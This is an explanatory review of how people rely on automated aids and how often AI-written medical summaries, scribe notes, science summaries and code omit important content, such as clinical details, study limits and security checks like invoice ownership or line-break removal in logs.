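More recent experiments test how each kind of error by the aid changes people's behaviour. They separate compliance, which is acting on an alert, from reliance, which is carrying on as normal when there is no alert. Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, gives the example of a smoke detector. Leaving the building when it sounds is compliance, and staying inside when it is quiet is reliance.

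Designers can usually trade misses against false alarms by changing how much evidence sets off the alert. Earlier work had found that false alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance. But false alarms are often easier to notice than misses, which could have explained the difference.

Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) made the two errors equally noticeable in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*. Their 68 participants monitored simulated drones with an aid that warned of collisions. According to co-author Yamani, one version of the aid was perfect and three were 70% reliable. Of those three, one leaned towards false alarms and another towards misses.

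Jackson and colleagues found that unreliable aids reduced trust by similar amounts whichever error they made. However, people acted on alerts more often when the aid was prone to misses, and relied on the absence of an alert more often when it was prone to false alarms. The asymmetry therefore does not depend on false alarms being more noticeable.

Yamani adds that changes in trust accounted for some of the effect on compliance but not for the effect on reliance. If that holds elsewhere, asking reviewers how much they trust an AI checker may not reveal what they do when it flags nothing. He also calls error rates of about 30% unrealistically high, and people may behave differently with an aid that fails once in a hundred cases.

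An unreliable aid can also reduce people's trust in, and use of, a perfectly reliable one. Jackson (2026) found this in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, where participants monitored two drones at once. However, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a paper on imperfect alerts, notes that people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable even when they would do better to ignore it.

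### From alarms to drafts

In document review, the closest match to the cockpit is a reviewer who uses an AI checker to look for errors in a draft. Suppose the checker flags the wrong figure of 6.4 in the zelprimide summary but does not flag the missing heart caveat. A doctor who corrects the figure and signs the summary has made an operator omission error. If the checker wrongly flags a correct dose and the doctor changes it, that is an operator commission error. The flight experiments suggest that some doctors would have noticed the missing caveat if they had not been relying on the checker to point it out. A later section covers how often AI checkers fail to flag omissions.

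Omissions were easier to notice in the flight simulator than they would be in the doctor's review. When the aid missed an event, a needle still moved into a red zone on a display that the student knew to be accurate, whereas nothing in the twelve-page report marks the heart caveat as important. Students without an aid noticed 97% of the events. A doctor comparing a summary with a report by eye would probably do much worse, and so would lose less by reading less carefully when using the checker. The checker could improve the review overall even if the doctor relied on it too much, just as the aid raised the students' total score.

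The students also had only ten seconds to respond to a gauge before it returned to normal, and they were steering at the same time. A doctor can take longer, though perhaps not much longer in a busy clinic. Even with enough time to search the report, the doctor needs a reason to do so.

The more serious difference is that doctors would discover many more of the checker's false alarms than of its misses. Participants in the drone experiment could notice the aid's misses as easily as its false alarms, and the life-support students checked more carefully after a failure they knew about. A doctor who looks up a wrongly flagged dose discovers the false alarm at once. If the checker misses the heart caveat, the doctor finds out only by reading the report anyway or when a patient comes to harm, and perhaps not even then. The drone results suggest that this experience would make doctors slower to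 act on the checker's flags and readier to rely on it when it flags nothing, even if it missed more than it wrongly flagged.

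## What AI summaries and notes leave out

In the flight experiments, researchers planned the automated aid's errors, six of each kind. In real AI drafts, researchers have to find the errors and count them, usually by comparing each draft with its source. Most of this work is in medicine, where omissions usually outnumber mistakes. However, published omission figures range from about 3% to 86%, and much of that range comes from differences in how researchers count.

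Reiter argues that researchers who build and test language systems have neglected omissions. He searched the 2025 papers from two of the field's main conferences and found 96 that matched "hallucination" and none that matched "omission" at one, and 64 and one at the other. In a collection of the field's papers up to early 2024, the ratio was only about five to one. A keyword search misses papers that discuss omissions as "coverage" or "completeness", so the real gap is probably smaller. Reiter suspects that researchers prefer to study hallucinations partly because they are easier to detect.

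### Rates in medical summaries

One of the lowest omission rates comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), in which fifty doctors checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes. The doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions in 3.45% of transcript sentences, according to Fox and colleagues, who point out that the work is affiliated with a company that sells such software.

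Williams and colleagues found far higher rates in their study of 100 emergency department visits. GPT-4's summaries left out clinically relevant information in 47% of cases, contained a hallucination in 42%, and contained an inaccuracy in 10%. Some summaries had more than one kind of error, and only 33% had none.

These results are closer than they look, because one is a percentage of sentences and the other a percentage of summaries. If each sentence in a transcript had an independent 3.45% chance of being an omission, a transcript of 18 sentences would have a 47% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9655¹⁸ ≈ 0.47). Real transcripts are usually longer. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on flagging errors in medical summaries, the conversations between doctors and patients average 52 sentences, which would raise the chance to 84%. Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations,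 so the real figure would be lower. Even so, two equally good programs could have error rates of 3% by sentence and 47% by summary.

Williams and colleagues also recorded what the summaries left out. The most common omissions were findings from the doctor's examination, such as a heart murmur or a cut (13 cases), followed by scans and X-rays (eight cases). One summary did not mention the concern that the patient had taken an overdose of Tylenol.

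The hallucination rate in this study is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use. Of the 48 hallucinations that the reviewers classified, 15 came from GPT-4 filling in blacked-out text, as in the "headache" example earlier. A hospital's own software would have the full note.

Omissions may be harder to reduce than inaccuracies or hallucinations. In the study, inaccuracies appeared in 36% of summaries by the older model, GPT-3.5, and 10% of those by GPT-4, while hallucinations fell from 64% to 42%. Omissions fell only from 50% to 47%, although GPT-4's summaries were also about a third shorter. The comparison covers only two models, both from 2023, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

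How much important information a summary omits seems to depend heavily on how much it has to shorten its source. Bedi and colleagues had one AI model, Llama 3.3, summarise five kinds of medical text. A second model, GPT-5, then marked summary sentences that the source did not support and important source sentences that were missing from the summary.

| Text that Llama 3.3 summarised | Average sentences in the source | How many times shorter the summary is | Unsupported sentences | Important sentences left out |
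|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 8 | 1.6 | 6.6% | 9.3% |
| Consultations | 52 | 1.8 | 4.4% | 11.4% |
| Records of a hospital stay | 115 | 6.7 | 6.1% | 48.6% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 12.9 | 4.4% | 43.5% |
| Notes for a discharge summary | 359 | 10.0 | 8.5% | 61.0% |

The rate of unsupported sentences hardly changes down the table, but the omission rate is more than six times as high in the last row as in the first. Someone reviewing a summary of a long record therefore probably has many more omissions to find than someone reviewing a short note, and more source text to search.

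The highest omission rates, however, depend on a broad standard for what a summary should include. A summary a tenth as long as its source could hardly include everything in 61% of the source's sentences. GPT-5 used a human-written summary as a guide to what was important. On a sample of 46 documents, it agreed with two clinicians about omissions slightly less than they agreed with each other.

### Audits of AI scribes

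AI scribes are the most heavily audited products of this kind. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) played recordings of eight acted consultations to seven commercial scribes and compared the notes with a transcript. Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors, factual inaccuracies 8.3% and hallucinations 7.8%. The typical number of omissions per consultation ranged from one to six, depending on the product. The scribes left out details such as family history, smoking habits and medication details.

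Fox and colleagues collect the results of several other audits. Biro and colleagues had trainee doctors read scripted consultations to two products, and found that omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. This study is separate from Biro's experiment on what physicians notice. Anderson and colleagues tested five products on 14 simulated consultations and found that 76.3% of errors were omissions. Kernberg and colleagues gave transcripts to ChatGPT-4 instead of testing a commercial scribe, and found that 86.3% of errors were omissions.

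These figures are all shares of errors, so they don't show how common errors are. A scribe that makes one omission in a hundred notes and no other errors would have an omission share of 100%. A product with a high omission share can also still be useful. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes in Canadian primary care and rated every product's notes good to excellent, but still found persistent omissions.

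Draper and colleagues noticed that each scribe wrote notes of about the same length whatever the consultation, even though the headache consultation lasted about five minutes and the diarrhoea consultation about eleven. This may help explain why scribes omit so much, because a scribe that aims for a fixed length has to leave out more of a longer conversation. But products that wrote longer notes did not make reliably fewer errors, so a fixed length cannot be the whole explanation. The scribes did worst where the doctor was unsure of the diagnosis and best on the headache, where the doctor stated a clear diagnosis and plan.

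In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who used AI summaries of their patients' records at work wrote 147 sets of comments on them. Most of the feedback was positive. When the physicians found problems, they described missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations.

### The census of three scribes

The scribe audit by Fox and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is the largest of these studies by number of notes. Three products wrote 565 notes on 142 consultations. Of these consultations, 57 were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, 45 came from a public set of American consultations, and the team wrote the other 40. An AI model read each note twelve times, eleven times for a specific kind of error and once for errors of any kind, and proposed 13,678 errors. A filter for importance left 5,898.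 A panel of AI models then tried to refute these and upheld 618.

At least one upheld error appeared in 177 notes (31.3%). The scribes had no access to patient records, which would normally supply the patient's name and sex and help with dates. Without invented identities and dates, the figure is 24.8%. Many of the 618 findings are duplicates, and Fox and colleagues estimate that there are about 265 distinct errors.

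The largest group, 111 findings, concerned allergies and medication. In one consultation the patient answered a question about allergies, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. Another 53 findings were diagnoses that the doctor said aloud but the note left out. For example, a doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis. All 53 came from one product and occurred in both of its note formats, so the product's design is a more likely cause than chance.

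The allergy group included at least one unsupported claim as well as omissions. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

Omissions made up 23.1% of the upheld errors, well below the 54% to 86% in the earlier audits. Fox and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the strictness of their panel, not to better scribes. Wrong statements made up 33.5% of the errors, additions 29.3%, and misplaced text most of the rest.

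Two clinicians checked samples of the upheld errors. One, an author, agreed with 20 of 21, and the other, who was independent, agreed with all 12. But the same clinicians also judged all 13 rejected errors genuine, so they may have been inclined to accept any error they were shown.

### Whether clinicians leave out less

Fox and colleagues did not have clinicians write notes on the same consultations, so the census cannot show whether AI notes are worse than the notes they replace. In a companion study, Fox and colleagues used AI models to compare 98 clinician-written notes with the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, which suggests that the human standard is not very high. Among the British notes, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. However, the comparison required a note to match its transcript closely, and a clinician may deliberately leave out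 some of what a patient said.

In some comparisons, AI summaries have omitted less than clinicians' summaries. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* had clinicians rate summaries of simulated patient records, without limiting the ratings to errors. The AI summary scored higher in 25 of 70 cases, and one reason the raters gave was that it had not omitted important information. Some of the clinicians' summaries in those cases lacked detail, and one had a significant omission. Because these are only the cases where the AI scored higher, they do not show whether AI or clinicians omit more overall.

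### Which errors could do more harm

Counting every error equally could make omissions look more serious than they are, since many are trivial. Draper and colleagues asked four doctors to rate how much each error might matter. The doctors gave a high severity score to 18.8% of hallucinations and 17.6% of factual inaccuracies, but only 5.3% of omissions. Because omissions were so common, they still made up 60% of the severe errors.

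The pattern was less clear in the emergency department study, where an experienced doctor scored each error's potential for harm from 0 to 7. Inaccuracies averaged 0.70, omissions 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42. Only three errors in 100 summaries had the potential for permanent harm. Two were omissions. One summary did not mention that the hospital had activated its emergency stroke response, and another left out an eye pressure measurement. The third was a hallucination in which GPT-4 attributed a patient's vertigo to a stroke when the diagnosis was a migraine.

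Hallucinations can matter more than that average suggests. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari's team also judged that 44% of the hallucinations they found could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

Omissions are most prominent in medical advice. According to Reiter's summary, Wu and colleagues tested AI advice on 100 real cases and found potential for severe harm in 23% of them. Of these harms, 76% were harms of omission. This is partly because most patients with a serious problem need someone to act, so an adviser who recommends too little can do severe harm without stating anything false. A note that leaves out a symptom is different, because the doctor who heard about the symptom may remember it.

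### Research summaries that drop the limits

AI summaries can drop a qualifier, leaving a claim broader than the source supports. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) studied this in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, using 4,900 summaries from ten AI models. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles.

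One of the abstracts reported a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people with type 2 diabetes who were taking metformin or basal insulin, or neither. According to the abstract, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg improved blood sugar control more than a placebo over 26 weeks but had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option for improving glycaemic control" in young people with type 2 diabetes.

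The summary leaves out the dose, the placebo, the 26 weeks, the other medicines and the lack of effect on body mass index. These are all omissions, because a reviewer would fix them by adding the missing details. The word "safe" may be a mistake, because it does not appear in the quoted conclusion and a reviewer would have to delete it or find support for it elsewhere in the abstract. The summary is one short sentence, and nothing in it looks odd to someone who has not read the abstract.

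Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three signs that a conclusion was broad: it described a whole category of people or things without a number, it was in the present tense, or it recommended an action. They did not count every dropped qualifier. Utrecht University's statement about the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, gives the example of "The treatment was effective in this study" becoming "The treatment is effective". Two researchers classified the texts, and a third, who did not know where each text came from, classified 100 of them and largely agreed.

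Summaries from six of the ten models contained broad conclusions significantly more often than the abstracts did. The table gives the number of broad conclusions among 100 medical abstracts and among their summaries, which were generated with and without a request not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Who wrote the text | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers (the original abstracts) | 20 | Not applicable |
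| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made most models' conclusions broader. Claude was the exception, and overall the Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, a parallel with people who think of something more after being told not to. The request did not mention the study's limits, which might explain why it didn't help, but not why it made conclusions broader.

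For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the AI summaries with summaries by medical experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as nearly five times as likely, but an odds ratio overstates how much more likely an outcome is when that outcome is common. For the medical abstracts, for example, ChatGPT-4o had an odds ratio of 9, but it wrote broad conclusions only three to four times as often as the researchers had.

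The main criticism of the study, made by Grawitch in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, is that a summary can count as an overgeneralisation even if it is a reasonable inference from the paper it summarises. In leading medical journals, the abstract is the most cautious part of a paper, and authors routinely claim more in the discussion section. Readers also expect a summary to do some interpreting. Grawitch therefore considers the study good evidence that AI models change the wording of scientific claims, but much weaker evidence that they mislead people.

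Peters and Chin-Yee accept part of this. They judged only whether a summary went beyond its source text, not whether the broader claims were justified. They argue that someone who asks for a summary is entitled to one that keeps the text's scope.

Both sides have a point, because the criteria mix serious errors with harmless ones. Changing "did not result in" to "does not" in a sentence about coffee and heartbeats may mislead nobody, but leaving out the 26-week limit on dulaglutide could matter to a doctor planning years of treatment. The criteria can also miss serious errors. The summary "zelprimide was safe for adults with chronic migraine" would probably pass because it is in the past tense, even though it omits the condition about heart disease. The published percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many AI summaries would mislead a reader, and could be too high or too low.

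The results may also be out of date. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest models in their study in March 2025. Grawitch later used their three prompts to have ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise the study itself, and did not reliably see the same errors. He calls this check anecdotal, and it covered only one article.

### Meetings, books and legal work

Journalists have run a similar test on local government meetings. *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025), by Hilke Schellmann in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, compared summaries from four chatbots with ones her team had written. Each chatbot answered six prompts five times for meetings in Georgia, Ohio and New York. In summaries of about 200 words, every chatbot except Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the people, with more facts and almost no hallucinations. In summaries of about 500 words, the chatbots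 included only about half the facts in the human versions.

Surprisingly, the chatbots did worse on long summaries than on short ones. The human writers spent three to four hours on each summary, and that effort may show more in a long one. But the chatbots may also have chosen other facts that were just as important. A second journalist's summaries of the same meetings would have helped show how much of the missing half was a matter of taste.

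The omissions were larger when Schellmann's team compared the results of five AI tools that search for scientific papers with the citations in four published literature reviews. Most of the tools found less than 6% of the papers that the human authors had cited, and their results hardly overlapped. A reader of such a list sees papers that look relevant but can't tell from it how many are missing.

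An earlier study, *FABLES* (Kim and colleagues, 2024), looked at both faithfulness and the choice of content in AI summaries of whole books. Peters and Chin-Yee cite its finding that Claude's summaries were more faithful than GPT's, which concerns mistakes rather than omissions.

Reiter reports that one of his students is testing AI on a legal task with a company that considers omissions the biggest problem, but he gives no omission rate for legal work. A rate would be hard to measure because a legal brief has no single source to compare it with.

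### Why the counts disagree

Hallucination rates are hard to compare across studies, most obviously because they are percentages of different things. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of AI medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies in which the rates ran from 1.47% to 61.6%. Omission rates are just as hard to compare.

Omission rates are more similar when studies use the same unit, in this case the note. Fox and colleagues describe a study in which Taylor and colleagues asked physicians to assess 356 notes that an AI scribe had drafted for them, and 18% of the notes had an accidental omission. In the census, 15.4% of notes had an upheld omission. The two teams found omissions in very different ways, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

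| Study | Omission figure | Percentage of what | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 3.45% | Sentences in the transcript | 50 doctors |
| Bedi and colleagues | 9.3% to 61.0% | Sentences in the source | GPT-5 |
| Fox and colleagues | 15.4% | Notes | A panel of AI models |
| Taylor and colleagues | 18% | Notes | Physicians assessing their own notes |
| Fox and colleagues | 23.1% | Errors | A panel of AI models |
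| Williams and colleagues | 47% | Summaries | Emergency doctors |
| Draper and colleagues | 83.8% | Errors | Researchers using a transcript |

The figures also depend on who decides what is important. Draper and colleagues counted any clinical detail that the scribe had left out, so they found many omissions that the doctors later rated as minor. A software company can get a much better figure by counting only major or critical gaps as defects. One that did so, cited by Fox and colleagues, advertised that its notes captured 90.2% of the relevant information.

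Readers of the same summary can want different things from it. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, raters assessed AI summaries of calls about patients with heart attacks. They often praised the summaries for filtering out unimportant parts of the conversation, but they also noted that this shortening left out test results and history that the receiving hospital could have used.

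Researchers must also decide where a fact has to appear to count as included. The census panel accepted a fact anywhere in the note, but one widely used scheme counts it as missing if it isn't in the section where it belongs.

Finally, the result depends on how strict the reviewer is and which AI model it uses. In the experiment described earlier, where Fox and colleagues changed only the AI reviewer's instructions, the strict reviewer upheld at least one error in 27.8% of the 115 notes, and the lenient one did so in 96.5%. A different AI model with the same strict instructions found errors in 54.8% of the notes.

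The choice of reviewer changed the mix of errors as well as the total. Omissions were 22.3% of the errors the stricter model upheld and 33.9% of those the gentler one upheld. In the full census, the panel upheld 24.6% of proposed fabrications but only 6.1% of proposed omissions. If it had upheld both at the same 24.6% rate, it would have upheld about 316 omissions from the search for omissions instead of 78, and omissions would have been the largest group.

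Bergman and colleagues, who work for a company that makes an AI scribe, compared AI notes with clinicians' notes on 385 consultations in five countries. Clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of the AI notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Vachhani and colleagues, who also work for a company, found that the share of notes with errors fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when they stopped counting reasonable clinical inferences as unsupported.

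The clinicians' lower figure could mean that they missed errors or that the automated reviewer raised false alarms, and the two percentages don't show which. Asking more clinicians might not settle the question. When Bergman and colleagues asked ten clinicians whether flagged errors were genuine, their answers agreed only a little better than chance (0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A hospital choosing a scribe can learn little from an error rate without a description of how the company measured it.

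### Why audits cannot show what reviewers miss

An audit counts the errors in a draft, but a doctor who reviews the draft may fill in what it omits. Fox and colleagues make this point about their census. They expect doctors to miss invented dates because they look plausible, but they did not measure what a doctor would catch before signing.

A high share of omissions in signed notes would not show that omissions are harder to notice, because scribes may make more omissions than mistakes to begin with. Draper and colleagues found about 84 omissions for every 16 mistakes. If doctors caught half of each, the signed notes would still contain 42 omissions for every eight mistakes.

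If people overlook omissions more often than mistakes, human auditors will undercount them too, and the true share of omissions would be even higher than the published one. Taylor's physicians, who assessed their own notes, are especially likely to have undercounted. But auditors generally have a transcript, a list of error types to look for and plenty of time. A doctor signing a note at the end of a clinic may have only a memory of the conversation, so the errors auditors find are a poor guide to what that doctor would find.

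Ten physicians commented on AI summaries they used at work, which is closer to ordinary review. Their comments show that doctors notice some omissions without being told to look. The comments don't show whether the physicians noticed omissions as easily as mistakes, because the summaries may have contained more omissions than mistakes, and nobody counted the errors the physicians missed.

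## Security checks missing from AI-written code

Researchers can often run AI-written code and attack it, which gives them firmer evidence of omissions than auditing an AI summary, where they have to decide what it should have contained. Most of this work concerns security, because a program can lack a security check and still do everything its users ask of it.

### A program that passes its tests

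The invoice page from the first section might look like this in Python:

```python
@app.route("/invoices/<int:number>")
@login_required
def show_invoice(number):
    invoice = find_invoice(number)
    if invoice is None:
        abort(404)
    return render_template("invoice.html", invoice=invoice)
```

The first line links the code to web addresses such as `/invoices/1041`, and the second blocks anyone who has not logged in. The function then looks up the invoice, returns a "not found" page (error 404) if it doesn't exist, and otherwise displays it.

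Programmers usually check such code with functional tests, which are short programs that confirm it does what people want from it. Two sensible tests for this page would be:

```python
def test_customer_sees_invoice():
    log_in("ana")
    assert "Total: £180" in open_page("/invoices/1041")

def test_unknown_invoice():
    log_in("ana")
    assert "Not found" in open_page("/invoices/9999")
```

Both tests pass. Ana sees her own invoice with the right total, and a number that doesn't exist produces an error page. But the program never checks whose invoice it is displaying, so Ana can read everyone else's too. The fix is to add two lines before the last one:

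```python
    if invoice.customer != current_user:
        abort(404)
```

A third test, in which another customer asks for Ana's invoice, would have exposed the problem. But anyone who thought of that test would probably have written the check too. If one AI model writes both the program and its tests, the same gap may well appear in both.

The page looks carefully written because it already checks that the visitor has logged in and that the invoice exists. Even a reviewer who wonders whether the visitor owns the invoice can't tell from these lines whether that check is missing, because `find_invoice` might return only invoices that belong to the logged-in visitor. The reviewer has to open that function to find out.

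Missing checks on user input are similar. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a shopping-list program that asks how many items the list will have and reserves memory for that many, without checking that the number is reasonable. The program works for ordinary numbers such as 12. The same few lines also mistakenly read the number in a format that allows negative values and store it in a variable that doesn't. A reviewer who knows the language can see that those two lines conflict, but the missing limit creates no such conflict.

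Insecure AI-written code occasionally includes a warning. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), a comparison of several models, found insecure programs with comments from the model such as "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" A reviewer who reads that comment can learn of the problem without having to notice the missing check.

### From Copilot to coding agents

Pearce and colleagues tested AI-written code in 2021, soon after GitHub released a preview of Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. They wrote 89 unfinished programs that would be easy to complete insecurely and had Copilot finish them. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable.

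Pearce and colleagues did not test whether the programs worked, so the 40% is a share of all programs, and one that didn't work could count as secure. They also relied partly on CodeQL, which scans code for known insecure patterns, and such scanners can miss many weaknesses. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, cite another study of Copilot in which CodeQL found the weakness in 18% of programs and people found it in 74%.

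In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had 11 AI models write the back ends of web applications, the parts that run on a server and handle users' data, then tested whether each program worked and attacked it. Each model wrote 28 applications, including a shopping cart, a message board and a login page, in each of 14 programming frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. OpenAI's o1 had the highest share of working programs, at only 60%. For each model, the attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs.

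Some weaknesses were far more common than others. One task was to write a logging application, which saves messages to a file, one per line. If the application doesn't remove line breaks from a message, a user can forge extra entries. Almost every working version had this weakness. A general reminder to follow good security practice reduced the share only to 96%, while an instruction that named the weakness reduced it to 32%. So the models could often write code to remove the line breaks, but rarely did unless the request named the weakness.

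In *BaxBench*, the models wrote programs from scratch. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents, which are AI systems that can edit files, run programs and revise their work. Vibe coding means building software by describing what you want and barely reviewing the code. Zhao and colleagues collected 186 features from 100 open-source projects. Human developers had first written each feature insecurely and later fixed it. Zhao and colleagues removed each feature and had an agent write it again.

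SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced the most working features. Of its attempts, 57.0% worked but only 11.8% were both working and secure, so 79% of its working features were insecure. The requests already included a general reminder about security. When Zhao and colleagues also named the type of weakness to avoid, 73% of the working features were still insecure. Naming the weakness helped much more in the logging application, perhaps because the fix there is a single step in a short program, whereas these projects averaged 236,000 lines of code.

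One of the features kept visitors to a website logged in. For safety, a login should expire. The agent's code recorded when each login began and how long it could last, but never checked whether that time had passed, so an old login would work indefinitely. A reviewer might well see the variable for the maximum age and assume that the program enforces it.

The 79% is probably much higher than the rate for ordinary requests, because Zhao and colleagues chose only features whose first human-written version was insecure. For the same reason, the figure doesn't show whether agents are worse than human developers.

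### The newest models

Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models from seven companies, including several released in the summer of 2026. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 short tasks, and the requests did not mention security. Among the companies' newest flagship models, the share of programs that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

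These are shares of all programs, so they look lower than the earlier figures. Since 94% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs worked, about 30% of its working programs were insecure. Gemini 1.5 Pro, its 2024 predecessor, had almost the same share of programs that worked but were insecure, about 31%. But only 69% of its programs worked, so about 44% of its working programs were insecure. Google's models therefore improved more than the headline measure suggests.

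Newer models improved on some weaknesses but not on log forging, which remained close to its maximum in every company's models, for the same reason as in *BaxBench*. The programs had a similar weakness in the headers that a web server sends with each page. They checked that the header was the right type of data but did not remove line breaks before using it. As with the invoice page, seeing one check could make a reviewer less likely to suspect that another was missing.

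The table compares the four studies. For the third, it shows the agent with the most working features, and for the fourth, the newest flagship model with the largest share of insecure programs.

| Study | What the AI wrote | Share that worked | Insecure share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | Completions of short programs | Not tested | About 40% of all programs |
| Vero and colleagues | Back ends of web applications | Up to 60% | About half of working programs |
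| Zhao and colleagues | Features in existing projects (SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet) | 57% | 79% of working features |
| Santos de Moura and colleagues | Short programs (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 94% | About 30% of working programs |

The differences between the rows mostly reflect the tasks, so the table doesn't show a trend over time. A larger program also has more ways to be insecure. A program with three possible weaknesses, each with an independent 20% chance of occurring, has a 49% chance of at least one (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49). Vero and colleagues looked for about three types of weakness per application, while Santos de Moura and colleagues tested for one per task.

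### How many weaknesses are missing checks

It is hard to say what share of these weaknesses are omissions, because researchers classify them with the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of software flaw types that often doesn't distinguish a missing check from a wrong one. Of the 13 types Vero and colleagues tested for, seven have definitions that explicitly cover both, as in a program that "does not validate or incorrectly validates" its input.

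Zhao and colleagues describe four insecure features in detail. A developer could fix all four more or less by adding code, so they count as omissions by the test in the first section. But Zhao and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they may not be typical. In *BaxBench*, secure programs were about 6% longer than insecure ones for the same task. This is weak evidence that the insecure ones lacked something, because replacing an unsafe method with a safe one can also take more code.

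Vero and colleagues give the example of a calculator whose insecure version ran whatever the user typed as a program. It correctly works out "1 + 2*3" but would also run an attacker's commands. The secure version accepted only arithmetic and took 80 lines instead of 26. The insecure line is a mistake rather than an omission, since a reviewer would have to replace it. Functional tests did not expose it, just as they do not expose a missing check. But a reviewer can point to the faulty line, and many programmers would recognise it as dangerous on sight.

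Another mistake became more common in newer models. When a program had to search text, earlier models wrote a plain search, while the newest models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the user's search term as a pattern with special symbols. An attacker can write a pattern that takes the server a very long time to process. This could count as a mistake, because a developer could fix it by using a plain search, or as an omission, because adding a time limit would also fix it.

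Whether a check is missing also depends on the programmer's tools. Many websites give visitors a signed token when they log in, and to be secure, the program must specify which signing method it will accept. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that this step was missing from 73% of working programs in the language Go and 71% in C, but only 4% in Python. The Python library refuses to read a token until the programmer names a method, so a program without this step doesn't work. The omission therefore leaves a visible trace, like the gap in the circle in the search experiments.

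In SQL injection, a user's text becomes part of a database command. In 11 of the 12 *BaxBench* applications that Vero and colleagues tested for this weakness, at most 3% of working programs had it. This may be because database libraries usually provide a standard way of writing commands that keeps the user's text separate, so programmers who follow it are protected without an extra step. Alternatively, the models may have seen many more warnings about SQL injection, since it is one of the best-known flaws in web programming.

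### What the benchmarks leave out

Researchers test the code in these benchmarks without anyone reviewing it first, so the results show how many programs are insecure but not how many of those a reviewer would miss. A later section covers experiments with developers that address this question directly.

The tests also cover only some possible weaknesses. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) notes that *BaxBench* runs between one and four security tests on each application. In the paper's experiment, a model given written security requirements produced code with several protections that other versions almost never had and that no test looked for. The paper identified these by searching the text of the programs, which shows that a protection is present but not that it works. A program that passes every security test may therefore still lack checks that a careful reviewer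 would want.

The same paper also found that some programs failed functional tests because they enforced a security requirement the tests did not expect. If a benchmark counts some secure programs as broken, it will overstate the share of working programs that are insecure.

### A missing rule in Lovable's applications

Lovable is a service that builds web applications from a user's description. The applications usually store their data in an outside database that the visitor's browser contacts directly, so the database needs its own rules about who can see what, known as row-level security. In the invoice example, such a rule would let each customer read only the rows that hold their own invoices. The rule does the same job as the two missing lines of Python but is stored in the database, so someone who reviews only the program's code won't see whether it exists.

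On 20 March 2025, the software developer Matt Palmer found that applications built with Lovable often lacked secure rules of this kind. Palmer (2025) explains in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that attackers could read sensitive data and insert their own. The title refers to the flaw's number in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. PT Security's *PT-2025-23236 · Lovable · Lovable* (2025) reports that more than 170 applications were exposed. This count doesn't show how often Lovable's applications had the flaw.

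Lovable disputes the catalogue entry. According to *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the company says each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. That would make the customer the reviewer. But customers who rely on a service to write their code may not know that databases need access rules, and they would have had no reason to ask when they saw the finished application. There seems to be no public record of how many customers checked for these rules.

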